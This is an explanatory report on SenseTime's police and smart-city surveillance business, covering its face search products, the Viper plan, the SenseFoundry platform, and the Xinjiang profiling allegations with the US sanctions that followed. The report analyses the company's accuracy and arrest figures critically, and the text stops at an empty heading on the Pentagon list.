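# SenseTime's smart city and public security business: SenseFoundry and police deployments

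## SenseTime's first police products and the Viper plan

SenseTime is a Chinese computer vision company. Its software recognises faces, vehicles and other objects in images, and its customers have included phone makers, online lenders, shops and the police. Its police business began with face search, which compares one face with every face in a database. By 2018 SenseTime was also developing a much larger system, code-named Viper, to analyse up to 100,000 live camera feeds at once. It now sells city governments a broader platform called SenseFoundry.

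Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded SenseTime in October 2014 with 11 students, as Quartz reported in April 2018. Xu Li, one of Tang's protégés, became chief executive in 2015, and after a year spent mostly on research the company began launching products in 2016. Its first commercial boom came from peer-to-peer lending apps, which bought its software to check that a borrower's live face matched the photo on an ID card. This one-to-one comparison is fairly easy because the borrower wants to be recognised and holds still. Police wanted to do something harder, picking strangers out of a crowd, but they were still early customers. Harvard Business School's *SenseTime and Public Safety* (2018), a student essay, says police in Chongqing had the company's software in 2016.

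### The market for police video

China already had far more surveillance cameras than anyone could watch. *Backing Big Brother* (Jiang, 2017), a Reuters report, cites an estimate by the research firm IHS Markit of 176 million cameras, including those installed by private companies. IHS also valued the Chinese market for video surveillance equipment and software at $6.4 billion in 2016 and expected it to grow 12.4 percent a year through 2021. The American market was worth $2.9 billion and barely growing.

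Two state programmes account for much of the public-sector demand. Skynet, which Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018) dates to 2005, put cameras in cities and connected them to face recognition. Sharp Eyes extended this to towns and villages. It grew out of a scheme in Pingyi County, where the local government installed more than 28,500 cameras between 2013 and 2016, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Pingyi had about 300 police officers for a million people, so residents could watch the footage on their televisions and press a button to call the police. In 2015 nine Party and government bodies issued a similar national policy, and the target became full coverage of "key public spaces" by 2020.

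Official claims for these programmes deserve some suspicion. State media said that Skynet could scan the entire Chinese population in one second with 99.8 percent accuracy. Dahlia Peterson, an analyst at CSET, dismissed the claim, saying it ignored "glaring technical limitations". ChinaFile, an online magazine, reviewed some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and found a patchwork. Notices that mentioned Sharp Eyes led to more than 14 billion renminbi ($2.1 billion) of spending between 2016 and 2020. But when Chongxin county in Gansu province sought to buy nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as compatible with face recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple.

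The usual buyer was the public security bureau, the local police authority. Schmitz (2018) reported for NPR, in *Facial Recognition In China Is Big Business As Local Governments Boost Surveillance*, that SenseTime and its rival Megvii both sold to these bureaus under Sharp Eyes. In April 2018, SenseTime's marketing chief told Schmitz that the company worked with 40 of them. The company had given Reuters a figure of 40 local governments in November 2017, and Fortune reported "more than 40" in October 2018. The figure was probably a round number that nobody updated, though sales to new cities may have stalled for a year.

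SenseTime told Schmitz that it also supplied core technology to seven of China's ten largest security firms. Its software could therefore end up in a police system under another company's name.

Police forces gave SenseTime training data as well as money. Face recognition improves with more training images, and Xu told Quartz that some of the company's two billion training images came from government agencies. One branch of the Shenzhen government was letting SenseTime train its algorithms on the city's recorded surveillance video. Xu said the company could not access information linking faces to personal IDs or extract the footage for its own use.

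### How face search works

Software first finds the faces in a frame of video and cuts them out. This step often fails in the street. Yiou Intelligence's *鸟瞰人工智能应用市场* (2017), a Chinese market study of AI in the security industry, put the effective width of face recognition at about three metres and recommended face images of at least 100 by 100 pixels.

A neural network then turns the cropped face into a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on huge numbers of labelled photos until pictures of the same person produce vectors that lie close together and far from those of other people. The network learns the features during training, and the individual numbers usually have no simple meaning. News stories from the period often describe software measuring the distance between the eyes or the curve of the cheekbones, but that is closer to the older method,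 in which researchers chose the features by hand.

The police have a watchlist of photos of wanted people, which the same network has already converted into vectors. The software compares each passing face with every entry on the list and keeps the highest similarity score, which is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If that score reaches a threshold, an officer gets an alert with the two pictures. The officer compares them and decides whether to stop the person.

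Choosing the threshold is harder than it sounds, because a city scans so many people who are not wanted for anything. Here is an illustrative example, with invented numbers. Cameras scan a million faces a day against a watchlist of 10,000 people, and the software confuses two different people only once in ten million comparisons. That sounds superb. But each passer-by goes through 10,000 comparisons, so the chance of a false alert per person is about

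10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.1 percent,

and a million faces yield roughly 1,000 false alarms a day. Say that 20 wanted people also walk past, and the software catches 18 of them. Officers now have 1,018 alerts to deal with, of which 18 are right. The recall (the share of wanted people who trigger an alert) is an excellent 90 percent. The precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is under 2 percent.

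The police could raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts false matches to one in a billion comparisons, or ten false alarms a day, but the software now catches only 12 of the 20 wanted people. Precision rises to 55 percent, and the software misses eight wanted people instead of two. A better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error, but the police would still have to trade missed matches against false alarms.

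The length of the watchlist matters just as much. Yiou Intelligence described servers of the time that could handle blacklists of several hundred thousand faces. With 300,000 names on the list and the original error rate, the imaginary city would get about 30,000 false alarms a day.

This is why a similarity score or an accuracy percentage means little by itself. In the comments under Miller's *Dahua Face Search Test Using Timothy Mcveigh* (2018), a post on the surveillance industry site IPVM, John Honovich discussed a demonstration in which a sketch matched a mugshot at 83 percent. He asked how many other people would score above 83 percent in a real system holding thousands of faces. The same question applies to Skynet's 99.8 percent accuracy figure.

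### SenseFace and SenseTotem

SenseFace was SenseTime's product for live cameras. In a demonstration video described by Scroll.in, the software identifies people by matching their faces from CCTV with a database. The public security department of Yunnan province used it for "target surveillance, trajectory analysis and population management", according to Veritone's *China is Investing Heavily in AI-Based Surveillance*. Trajectory analysis means combining sightings of one person from different cameras into a route. SenseTime used a version of this on its own staff. At the Beijing headquarters, Schmitz saw a map that used camera data to show where employees had been during the day.

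Veritone also gives the commonly repeated capacity figure of more than 1,000 live streams. Veritone sells AI software and its post is a weak source, but the number is plausible. Yicai Global's *SenseTime Collaborates With Huawei to Introduce Ultra High-Precision Facial Recognition Solution* reports that the two companies unveiled a server in October 2017 that could run face recognition on 224 high-definition streams. Five of these servers would be enough for 1,000 cameras.

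SenseTotem helped detectives identify people from pictures. Yiou Intelligence described a SenseTime system for this job under a generic Chinese title (roughly, "image intelligence analysis system"), and it is probably the same product. An investigator uploaded a face from crime scene footage, and the software searched a database of roughly 100 million images. It was designed to work with pictures that were blurred, dark, partly hidden or taken from a steep angle. Investigators could narrow the results with keywords and their own tags, and could use face matches to link separate cases to one suspect.

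False matches do less damage in this kind of work because a detective with one photo can spend an afternoon going through a ranked list of candidates, while an officer in a subway station has to decide about each alert before the person is gone. But with a poor image and a database of 100 million, some stranger is quite likely to look like a good match, so the result is a lead to check and not an identification.

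Police also bought software that did not depend on faces. Quartz reported that SenseTime's products could detect crowd movement, licence plates and vehicle types for them. In the showroom demonstration Schmitz watched, a camera pointed at the street labelled each car with its make, model, colour and plate number, and each pedestrian with their sex, clothing colour and whether they were an adult or a child. The industry term for turning footage into searchable records is video analytics.

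### Viper

Viper was a plan to do all of this on a far larger scale. The earliest known account is Bloomberg's *This Chinese Facial Recognition Surveillance Company Is Now the World’s Most Valuable* (2018), published on 9 April, when SenseTime had just raised $600 million from Alibaba and other investors. Bloomberg described a service still in development that would take in thousands of live feeds from traffic cameras, ATMs and face scanners at office doors, and automatically process and tag them in a single system. Any camera with adequate resolution would work. SenseTime ultimately aimed to handle 100,000 feeds at once. It planned at least five supercomputers in major Chinese cities over the following year to run Viper and other services. Police could use Viper to track vice, accidents and suspects on blacklists.

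A hundred thousand feeds is about a hundred times the reported capacity of SenseFace. At the Huawei machine's 224 streams per server, face recognition alone would need around 450 servers, which is expensive but plausible for a company building supercomputers. The network would also have to carry 400 gigabits per second, assuming 4 megabits per second per camera, the rate Yiou Intelligence used in its own estimates. Xu pointed to another difficulty, that video streams come in different formats. Devices such as ATMs and traffic cameras were not designed to feed the same system.

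Xie Yinan, a vice president of Megvii, told Schmitz that even the fastest servers could not support thousands of cameras capturing hundreds of millions of people. Xie was arguing that face recognition is not all-seeing, but Megvii sells it to the police and so had an interest in making that argument. The Huawei server suggests that thousands of cameras were manageable. Xie's other objection is stronger, because cameras mounted 2.8 metres above the ground often fail to capture a usable face, and more servers do not fix that.

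Viper's 100,000 feeds would have covered only about one in every 1,760 of the cameras that IHS counted nationwide. That would still have been an enormous system for a single city, and more cameras would have meant more false alarms. If each camera captured 1,000 faces a day, the imaginary city's error rate and 10,000-name watchlist would produce 100,000 false alarms daily.

Bloomberg asked Xu about privacy, and Xu replied, "It will not affect privacy because only authorized persons can access it." Restricting access addresses worries about hackers and nosy employees, but civil libertarians in the same article complained that the authorities, who are authorized users, had used such systems to track activists and oppress minorities in places like Xinjiang. Ji Feng, a poet and activist in Beijing, told Schmitz that after a fellow activist visited Ji's home, police used face recognition cameras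 to make an identification and then told the landlord, who threatened eviction. It is not known whose software the police used, but access controls of the kind Xu described would not have stopped them.

Viper is often dated to 2017, but no published account of it from that year is known. Jiang covered SenseTime's fundraising and police customers in November 2017 without mentioning Viper. Work on the project may well have begun that year anyway, since projects usually start before they are reported.

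It is also unclear what became of Viper, as there is no known public evidence that SenseTime finished it, renamed it or folded it into SenseFoundry. The last is the most natural guess, because companies don't usually sell products under their code names and SenseFoundry also analyses footage from many city cameras. The dates fit too, since the milestones listed in *History and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of SenseTime's 2021 prospectus, show research on SenseFoundry starting in 2017. But Viper is not on that list, and the two projects may have been separate. SenseTime was still announcing upgrades to SenseFoundry in December 2025, as reported by Shao (2025) in *SenseTime unveils upgraded SenseFoundry platform*.

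## How SenseFoundry turns city camera footage into alerts

SenseFoundry does much more than face search, and most of its tasks are more mundane. It can detect a missing manhole cover, a badly parked bicycle or a lorry spilling gravel, and assign someone to deal with it. The fullest description is in the Business chapter of SenseTime's 2021 prospectus. The company wrote that chapter to sell shares, and most of the available figures on how well the platform works come from it.

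### From camera to work order

The platform starts with a 3D model of the city, which the industry calls a digital twin. Cameras and other sensors send their data to cloud servers with graphics processors (GPUs), where AI models identify objects and events and place them at the matching spot in the 3D model. A frame of video becomes a record such as "bicycle, lying across the pavement, this corner, 8:14 am". Other models use these records to open a case, assign a worker and track the job until it is done.

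SenseTime also designed a chip, the STPU, to run its video models more cheaply. SenseTime says the chip cut SenseFoundry's hardware costs by 75 percent, and that one card can process between eight and 200 video streams, depending on the task. Viper's 100,000 feeds would need 500 cards at 200 streams each, or 12,500 cards at eight streams each, so the number of cameras a system can handle means little unless we know what it has to detect.

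Another component is a search engine that can search a database of 100 billion vectors, the lists of numbers that face search compares. China has about 1.4 billion people, so a database of ID photos would never need to be that large. SenseTime probably built the engine to search stored sightings. If 100,000 cameras each captured 1,000 faces a day, the database would take almost three years to fill, and an investigator with a new photo could look up where the same face had appeared during that time. However, SenseTime does not say what the vectors represent, and they could describe vehicles as well as faces.

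SenseFoundry uses more than 14,000 AI models, according to SenseTime, but this does not mean it can detect 14,000 different things. The company adapts its models to over 100 types of chip and may count each version separately. Its staff produced 8,377 models in the first half of 2021, or about 46 a day, which also suggests that many are small variations. SenseTime's platforms must also share many models, because its figures for five of them add up to about 31,700, while the company had about 22,000 models in total.

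### Detectors for rare events

Engineers can easily train a detector for cars because they have millions of pictures of them, but they have few pictures of road cave-ins, which are rare. SenseTime calls such rare events the long tail and says that together they make up the majority of real-world situations.

Engineers tackle this in two stages using SenseCore, the company's computing and model-training infrastructure. They first train a very large "base model" on images from many settings. The biggest in 2021 had over 30 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. They then adapt the base model with a small set of cave-in pictures. Because it can already tell roads, shadows, puddles and vehicles apart, it mainly has to learn the difference between a hole and, say, a patch of fresh tarmac. The result is a smaller, faster model for that one job.

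Engineers can then compress the model further, which matters because a city has to run these models on its video all day. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer digits, pruning deletes connections that contribute little, and distillation trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. If there are still too few pictures, SenseTime can reconstruct real streets in 3D and add artificial cars and pedestrians.

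Adapting a general model to a narrow task is standard practice and very likely reduces the training data needed. But the chapter gives no error rates for rare events, where false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones, as they do when police search crowds for a few wanted people.

SenseFoundry can also retrain on a city's own data. A training engine inside the platform uses the models' earlier results and information from the city's operations to update old models or produce new ones. If a worker checks a fire alert and finds steam from a noodle shop, the case could become a useful training example. But workers mostly visit places where there was an alert, so a fire that the software missed leads to no correction unless somebody reports it another way. This feedback should therefore reduce false alarms more easily than missed events.

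### The policing functions

SenseTime sorts SenseFoundry's applications into four groups, and three of them include work that police do.

| Application group | Examples | Policing functions |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility and traffic management | Congestion, traffic signals, highway hazards | Detecting traffic violations and collecting evidence |
| City services | Blocked emergency exits, shared bikes, roadside stalls | Public security management, crowd analysis, detecting prowling near restricted areas |
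| Environmental protection | Litter, waste dumping, shrinking green space | None listed |
| Emergency response | Fire, flooding, hazardous chemicals | Monitoring gatherings during epidemics |

SenseTime says only that, for public security management, the platform analyses the density, flow and "any anomalies" of crowds at attractions, tracks prowling near restricted areas, and detects smoke and fire. The company does not define an anomaly. Crowd analysis doesn't require identifying anyone, and software that warns of a crush at a tourist site could also alert police to a protest.

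The list of applications leaves out face recognition, the technology SenseTime made its name with, but the platform does have it. KrASIA's *SenseTime's AI makes sure you park your shared bike properly* includes face and vehicle recognition among SenseFoundry's functions, and SenseTime acknowledges elsewhere in the chapter that it collects "facial identification data" to develop the platform.

The chapter does not name police as customers either. It describes the customers generally as enterprises, "city administrators and public sector entities". It comes closest when it mentions traffic police using the software in a southern Chinese city and cameras on "law enforcement cars" in another. Yet SenseTime had claimed 40 public security bureaus as clients in 2018, and Quartz named Guangzhou and Shenzhen among its police partners that year. It is very unlikely that they had all stopped buying.

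Part of the explanation may be how SenseTime counts its customers. About a third of them in 2020 were system integrators, contractors that assemble a project from several suppliers' products. SenseTime counts the contractor, not the end user, as the customer, so a police bureau that bought through a contractor would not appear in the customer list. The vague wording was also convenient because software that detects rubbish and bicycles is easier to promote to investors than software for policing.

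### City A and its bicycles

SenseTime's main example is City A, which it describes as a first-tier city in East China that supports 30 million people a day. This is almost certainly Shanghai, the only one of China's four traditional first-tier cities in that region. The city divides its streets into blocks called grids, which staff used to patrol on foot to look for problems.

SenseFoundry turns this into a loop with four steps:

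1. The software discovers an incident, such as a heap of abandoned bicycles.
2. It files a case and dispatches it to a worker.
3. The worker deals with the problem.
4. The software verifies the result and closes the case.

The last step could save a lot of labour, because under the old system someone also had to confirm each repair. A camera should be able to show whether bicycles are gone, but it is less likely to show whether a manhole cover is still loose.

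KrASIA reports that dense groups of bicycles confuse traditional algorithms because the bikes vary in size and position, and that rubbish is hard to detect because it has no standard shape. The Shanghai system it describes used 630 cameras to cover an area along Jiangsu Road. SenseTime also planned to detect street peddlers and "disorderly drying", which means hanging laundry in the wrong place.

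SenseTime reports that in City A the time to detect and report a case fell from hours to minutes, and that the platform automatically dispatched 80 percent of the work of rearranging bicycles. Bicycle parking violations fell 35 percent from January to December 2020.

The time saving is easy to believe, since cameras film continuously and patrols pass only occasionally. The 35 percent figure is much weaker evidence because it compares two points in a year when the pandemic emptied Chinese streets and changed how people commuted. Bike-sharing companies may also have removed bicycles, or the city may have added parking spaces. SenseTime doesn't say how many trips people made, so the rate of bad parking per trip could have changed quite differently from the total.

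The two numbers are also not comparable if patrols counted violations in January and cameras counted them in December. Cameras would probably find more, so the true fall would probably be larger than 35 percent. KrASIA's article dates from around the middle of 2020, when SenseTime had just introduced the Jiangsu Road system. If the figure comes from that system, it may describe only one neighbourhood, and the software may have been running for only part of the year. A comparison with similar streets without the software would have been useful, but SenseTime offers none.

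### City B and its seat belts

SenseTime calls City B "an international metropolis", and it is probably one of the four foreign cities the company then served: Singapore, Dubai, Riyadh and Kuala Lumpur. SenseTime built 11 traffic applications for the city, using footage from cameras on law enforcement cars. It reports that the seat belt detector's precision and recall were both 94 percent.

Suppose the cars pass 1,000 drivers without seat belts. The detector catches 940 of them and misses 60. Since 94 percent of all alerts are correct, the total number of alerts is

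940 / 0.94 = 1,000,

of which about 60 accuse drivers who were wearing a belt. The detector for drivers using a phone was less consistent, with a recall of 93 to 94 percent and a precision of 86 to 96 percent. At the low end of that precision, 1,000 phone users would produce roughly 150 false alerts.

These are good results if they hold on the road, but precision depends on how many drivers break the rule. SenseTime does not say what mix of drivers it tested. If it used 1,000 belted and 1,000 unbelted drivers, since equal groups are common in tests, 60 false alerts would mean that it wrongly flagged 6 percent of belted drivers. On a road where 1,000 of 20,000 drivers are unbelted, the same detector would still catch 940 of them, but it would also flag 6 percent of the 19,000 belted drivers, or 1,140 people. Its precision would drop to 45 percent.

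This problem is smaller if SenseTime measured the 94 percent on real traffic, but it remains. If a seat belt campaign reduced the number of offenders, a larger share of alerts would be false. An officer should therefore check each picture before anyone is fined. SenseTime does not say whether officers did this in City B.

SenseTime reports over 1,000 alerts a day and "a detection rate over 95%" for a group of housing estates that used SenseFoundry-Enterprise, the version for companies. If "detection rate" means recall, as it usually does, the figure doesn't show how many of the alerts were false.

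### Where the training data comes from

SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, told Quartz in 2018 that "the government has the largest data set". Xu added that the original data was encrypted and that nobody could recover it.

In its prospectus, SenseTime says it develops SenseFoundry with street images that it shoots itself, buys from vendors, downloads from public datasets or generates by simulation. It says facial data comes only from "sources with direct authorization to us". The company also lists customers as a source of images for SenseFoundry-Enterprise, but not for the city platform. It says it does not acquire or process customer data when it provides SenseFoundry.

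A large qualification follows a few sentences later. Under their contracts, cities agree to provide data for training and upgrading SenseFoundry's models on the cities' own systems, at places they choose and under their supervision. This closely resembles what Xu described in Shenzhen, where SenseTime could train on recorded surveillance video but not take it away. The two accounts are therefore more consistent than they first seem, since in both the footage stays with the city and SenseTime still uses it to train its models.

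The contract terms could mean that the improved model must stay on the city's system. But SenseTime also advertises "privacy computing", a set of encryption techniques for training on a customer's data without moving the raw images. Such techniques can let a company use one customer's data to improve a model for another without copying any images. The prospectus does not make clear whether SenseTime did this with city footage.

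Xu's two billion training images are harder to reconcile with the prospectus, because some came from government agencies, which are not on the 2021 list of sources. SenseTime may have changed its practice as China's data laws tightened, or Xu may have counted images that never left government servers. Agencies may also have given the "direct authorization", as SenseTime does not specify whether permission must come from the people in the photos. The company also says its platform masks faces before training, but nobody can train a face recognition model on masked faces, so there must be an exception for facial data.

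### The 2025 upgrade

SenseTime announced a major upgrade to SenseFoundry on 9 December 2025. According to Shao, the upgrade combines small specialised models with large general ones and automates much of the work of making a detector.

The usual way to combine models is to have the small ones filter the video for the large one. A city that analyses one frame per second from each of 10,000 cameras processes 864 million frames a day, and running a large model on all of them would be extremely expensive. If the small models pass on only one frame in 100,000, the large model has 8,640 to examine, and it can reason about whether the white cloud outside the noodle shop is smoke or steam. This should remove many false alarms at a modest cost. However, the large model can't catch events that the small models miss, because it never receives those frames.

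The change in how people make detectors may matter more. Previously, specialists had to collect and label images, then train, test and install a model, and a city with an unusual request could face a long wait and a large bill. SenseTime's new "Agentic Training" system is meant to automate all these steps. Piao Yuankui, a senior director at the company, said that frontline engineers could now take part directly. If the system works as described, an engineer stationed in a city could build a detector for a local nuisance, or one that a police force wanted, without help from headquarters.

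SenseTime has not published a measured gain from the new system. Its launch announcement, SenseTime (2025), promises "actionable solutions" but contains no test results for the platform. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* claims that the system "fundamentally solves" the trade-off between computing cost and accuracy, but gives no figure for either. The company does report that the share of projects using multimodal models (which handle both images and text) and agent functions rose from nearly zero in 2024 to around 60 percent in 2025. Most of 2025 had passed before the announcement, so SenseTime must either have been selling some of these features already or be counting them loosely.

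In January 2026 SenseTime published SenseNova-MARS, a model that combines visual reasoning with image and text search, and the company says that city-level deployment has begun. In May SenseTime (2026) described SenseFoundry as a combination of its SenseNova large model and industry-specific models, and named public safety as one of its fields of expertise. SenseTime also says it has moved all its vision products onto the platform, so the SenseFoundry name now covers much more than city government.

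TechNode's *SenseTime open sources SenseNova-Vision unified vision model* (2026) reports that SenseTime took a more radical step in July, openly releasing SenseNova-Vision and a training dataset of 50 million samples. The model detects objects, reads text, outlines shapes and estimates depth, tasks that used to need separate specialist models. SenseTime's *2026H1 results* (2026) list it among the year's main models, but there is no public sign yet that SenseFoundry uses it. One such model could in principle replace much of the old library of 14,000, but a city would have to pay to run it on every camera, so the small detectors will probably stay in use for a while.

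## What police did with the software, and the Xinjiang allegations

### Which police forces used it

Accounts of SenseTime's police business name only a few forces. In April 2018 Quartz listed the security bureaus of Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Yunnan province, where police used the software to spot criminals in public places and to get leads from crime scene footage. SenseTime built SenseFace and SenseTotem for these jobs. At least one prison also used SenseTime's software for security.

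The company's larger claim, of about 40 police or local government users in 2017 and 2018, is hard to reconcile with the 21 Chinese cities reported in its 2021 prospectus as served at the end of 2018. The figures could both be right, since one city can contain many police customers. The later count may also cover only cities with SenseFoundry, which would leave out a city that had bought just a face search system.

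The Shanghai Public Security Bureau issued a tender for equipment for a city-wide video system called City Eye. Shanghai's 16 district branches and other police units were already grouping face images with software from different vendors, and the new system had to merge the results. A supplier that had sold to one branch could truthfully call the Shanghai police a customer. The tender is undated but cites a 2022 technical standard. It names no supplier, so it is not evidence that SenseTime sold Shanghai's police anything.

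Shenzhen's police had several suppliers too. Fortune described a crossing there where a giant screen showed jaywalkers' faces. The technology came from Intellifusion, a smaller local company. A story about face recognition in a city where SenseTime had customers may therefore not involve SenseTime.

Contract award notices are better evidence than customer lists because they can show the buyer, price and product. But SenseTime often sells through contractors, and a notice may name only the contractor.

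### The Guangzhou arrests

Police in Guangzhou, a city of about 15 million people, began using SenseTime's technology in 2017. By October 2018, Fortune reported, SenseTime was crediting the technology with over 2,000 identified suspects, over 800 arrests and nearly 100 solved cases.

Only about 40 percent of the identifications led to an arrest. In the other cases, the software may have picked the wrong person, or the police may have known who the person was but failed to find them. There were about eight arrests for every solved case. The most likely explanation is that most of the people arrested were already wanted, so the police had solved those cases before a camera found the suspect.

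SenseTime did not say how many faces the system scanned or how many innocent people it flagged. The Shanghai tender shows that police can ask for such figures. With a watchlist of around ten million faces, the system there must miss no more than 0.1 percent of the people on the list and wrongly flag no more than 0.01 percent of those who are not.

If Guangzhou's cameras scanned a million faces a day and the software met Shanghai's false alarm limit of 0.01 percent, it would produce 100 false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. If all 2,000 identifications were correct and came from live cameras in that year, they would make up about 5 percent of the alerts. The number of scans is invented, but software from 2017 would probably have had a higher false alarm rate than a limit set in 2022 or later allows. The Shanghai tender also requires comparing at least 80 million records a day with a national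 list of "key persons", people the police want to keep track of. At 80 million records a day, a 0.01 percent rate would produce 8,000 false alerts.

It is also unclear how many of the 800 people the police would have caught without the software. Chinese police check identity cards at hotels and railway stations, and would have found some fugitives that way. Comparing districts that got the software early with similar districts that got it late would have given a rough estimate, but SenseTime offered no such comparison.

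Figures for SenseTime's rival Megvii suggest that the industry counts loosely. Megvii told Jiang in November 2017 that it had helped police catch more than 3,000 fugitives. Almost a year later, Fortune cited a *Workers' Daily* report that cameras using Megvii's software had helped catch some 2,000 suspects since 2016. The two figures may cover different things, but they can't both be totals, because the later one is lower.

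The software very likely helped police in Guangzhou, especially when detectives had a photo but no name. But we can't tell from the figures how many more criminals the police caught, or how many innocent people they stopped, because of it.

### Mopeds in City C

SenseTime gave more detail about a more ordinary problem, policing mopeds. The prospectus describes City C as a first-tier city in South China with an area of about 2,000 square kilometres and more than 17 million people. This is almost certainly Shenzhen, since Guangzhou covers more than three times that area. The traffic police had too few officers to catch and trace moped riders who broke the rules, so they used SenseFoundry to help.

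SenseTime says the system has identified around 50,000 violations by moped riders. Monthly violations fell from 1,800 in December 2020 to around 800 in January 2021, and the share of riders and passengers wearing helmets rose from 44 to 94 percent.

The first two numbers are hard to reconcile. At 1,800 violations a month, reaching 50,000 would take more than two years. Either the system had been running since well before December 2020, perhaps with far more violations in its early months, or the monthly figure covers something narrower, such as the cases that police followed up. If the system had already been running for a long time, January does not provide a before-and-after test of the software.

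The helmet figures raise a similar problem. The share of people without helmets fell from 56 to 6 percent, a drop of 89 percent. If every violation had been a missing helmet and traffic had stayed the same, the monthly total would have fallen to about 190. The figures do fit if about 1,120 of December's violations involved helmets and the other 680 involved something else that did not change:

1,120 × 6/56 + 680 = 800.

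But if those 1,120 people were 56 percent of everyone the cameras checked, the cameras checked only 2,000 people in a month, in a city of 17 million. The monthly numbers probably cover only a few places or leave out most of the violations the cameras recorded.

Helmet use rose by 50 percentage points in one month, which is too sudden for a gradual change of habit and looks like riders reacting to a crackdown. China's police had begun a national campaign for helmets and seat belts in June 2020, and a local push with officers at junctions could have had the same effect as the software. But a camera that catches riders all day makes a fine much more likely, and may have made the crackdown possible. The software probably contributed to the rise, but there is no way to separate its effect from that of the fines and the officers.

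More than one month of data would make this easier to judge. SenseTime should have had most of another year's figures when it published the prospectus in December 2021. It may not have updated the example, or the later months may have been less impressive.

### Consent and responsibility

None of these deployments depended on the consent of the people filmed. SenseTime argues in its prospectus that China's Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras in public places where public security requires them. It adds that the Civil Code lets an organisation use someone's image without consent for reasonable acts that protect the public interest. City authorities may therefore not need consent to collect data with SenseTime's applications.

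The Personal Information Protection Law took effect only in November 2021, after the Guangzhou arrests and the moped crackdown. It requires whoever installs the cameras to put up clear signs, and it limits use of the images to public security unless the person filmed agrees to another use. This limit does little to restrain the police, since they can describe nearly all of their work as public security.

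SenseTime's Chinese legal adviser concluded that its city business complied with the law in all material respects. The adviser relied partly on SenseTime's privacy certifications, on the fact that the company does not itself choose to collect or store its customers' data, and on the absence of any significant lawsuit against SenseTime over what its city customers did. The last ground is weak because people can hardly sue SenseTime if they don't know whose software recognised them, and a police camera does not have to carry the software supplier's name.

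Under the contracts, the customer is responsible for the data and promises to obey the laws on data security and personal rights. If somebody sues SenseTime because the customer lacked a necessary consent, the customer must either deal with the dispute or help SenseTime defend itself and cover its losses. SenseTime can also end the contract. But its contract with a city cannot take away a third party's right to sue, and SenseTime warns investors that it could still face such claims.

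Fortune reported that SenseTime and Megvii disclaimed responsibility for how customers used their technology, saying they were suppliers and did not make the rules. Luciano Floridi, who directed Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab, replied that this excuse "has not worked since we started sharpening stones". When Quartz asked SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, about human rights, Xu compared AI to the industrial revolution, which could serve good or bad causes, and gave the search for missing children as an example of a good one.

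SenseTime's contracts let it train and upgrade models on the customer's own systems. It therefore has at least some opportunity to learn what the customer uses the models for, and it can refuse to provide the next upgrade. This gives it a weaker excuse for misuse than a company that has no contact with its product after the sale.

Compliance with Chinese law is also no answer when the complaint is about the Chinese state itself, as it is in Xinjiang.

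### The joint venture with Leon

Xinjiang is a region in north-western China and the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. By 2018 the authorities there were using face recognition, biometric data and internet monitoring to restrict Uyghurs' movements, officially to prevent radicalisation. They were also holding huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in camps.

In November 2017, SenseTime formed a joint venture for "smart policing" with Leon, one of Xinjiang's main suppliers of surveillance and data analysis technology. The Financial Times reported on 15 April 2019 that SenseTime had sold its stake in the venture.

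The joint venture is the most reliable evidence about SenseTime and Xinjiang, because it was SenseTime's own business decision and does not depend on anonymous witnesses. It shows that the company sought police work in the region with a partner already established there, but not what the venture installed or whom police found using it. After SenseTime sold its stake, any software that police had already installed could have kept working.

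### The New York Times report

One day before the news of the sale, The New York Times reported that Chinese police were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance, including in cities far from Xinjiang. In Sanmenxia, in central China, a police system had checked 500,000 times in a month whether residents were Uyghurs. The newspaper named SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk among the companies behind such software.

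Labelling people by ethnicity is a different task from face search. Engineers can train a network to do it much as SenseTime's showroom software labelled people by sex and clothing colour. Police can then ask for an alert whenever somebody who looks Uyghur walks into a neighbourhood, without a watchlist or any suspicion of a crime.

The Times relied on people with direct knowledge of the systems, and on police and company documents. These sources are good evidence that police used such systems but weaker evidence about SenseTime, because the article dealt with four suppliers together and their products may have differed. A SenseTime spokeswoman told the newspaper that the relevant teams were not aware of anyone using the company's technology for profiling.

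### The Entity List and the investment ban

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. The department added 28 organisations at once, including Megvii, Yitu and police bodies in Xinjiang. It said it did so because of their alleged part in China's campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, as quoted by the technology news site Verdict.

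The department did not publish a detailed case against SenseTime. The listing shows what the US government had concluded. The government may have had intelligence that it could not release, but outsiders cannot check that. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had an AI research programme with SenseTime, put the relationship under review. Axios reported in September 2021 that SenseTime was using a Shanghai subsidiary to get around the restrictions that the listing placed on its Beijing one.

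The US Treasury then banned American investment in the company on 10 December 2021, giving a more specific reason than the government had before. It said a SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen had developed face recognition software that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. In its patent applications, the subsidiary had highlighted that the software could identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses or masks.

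Technology companies patent many ideas they never use, so a patent application does not prove that a product exists or that anyone bought it. But the application strongly suggests that the police were not the only ones who had thought of looking for Uyghurs. SenseTime had told the BBC earlier in 2021 that such references were regrettable and predated its code of ethics.

SenseTime rejected the Treasury's accusations as unfounded, saying that they reflected a fundamental misperception of the company and that it had been caught up in a geopolitical dispute. The Treasury acted on 10 December, which is Human Rights Day and was also the day SenseTime was due to price its shares for its Hong Kong listing. The clash with the share pricing gives some support to SenseTime's complaint, but Human Rights Day is a more ordinary explanation for the date, and the timing has no bearing on whether the accusations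 are true.

The company postponed the share sale on 13 December, relaunched it a week later and completed it on 30 December. Its American lawyers argued that the ban did not cover the parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands.

### The Pentagon list

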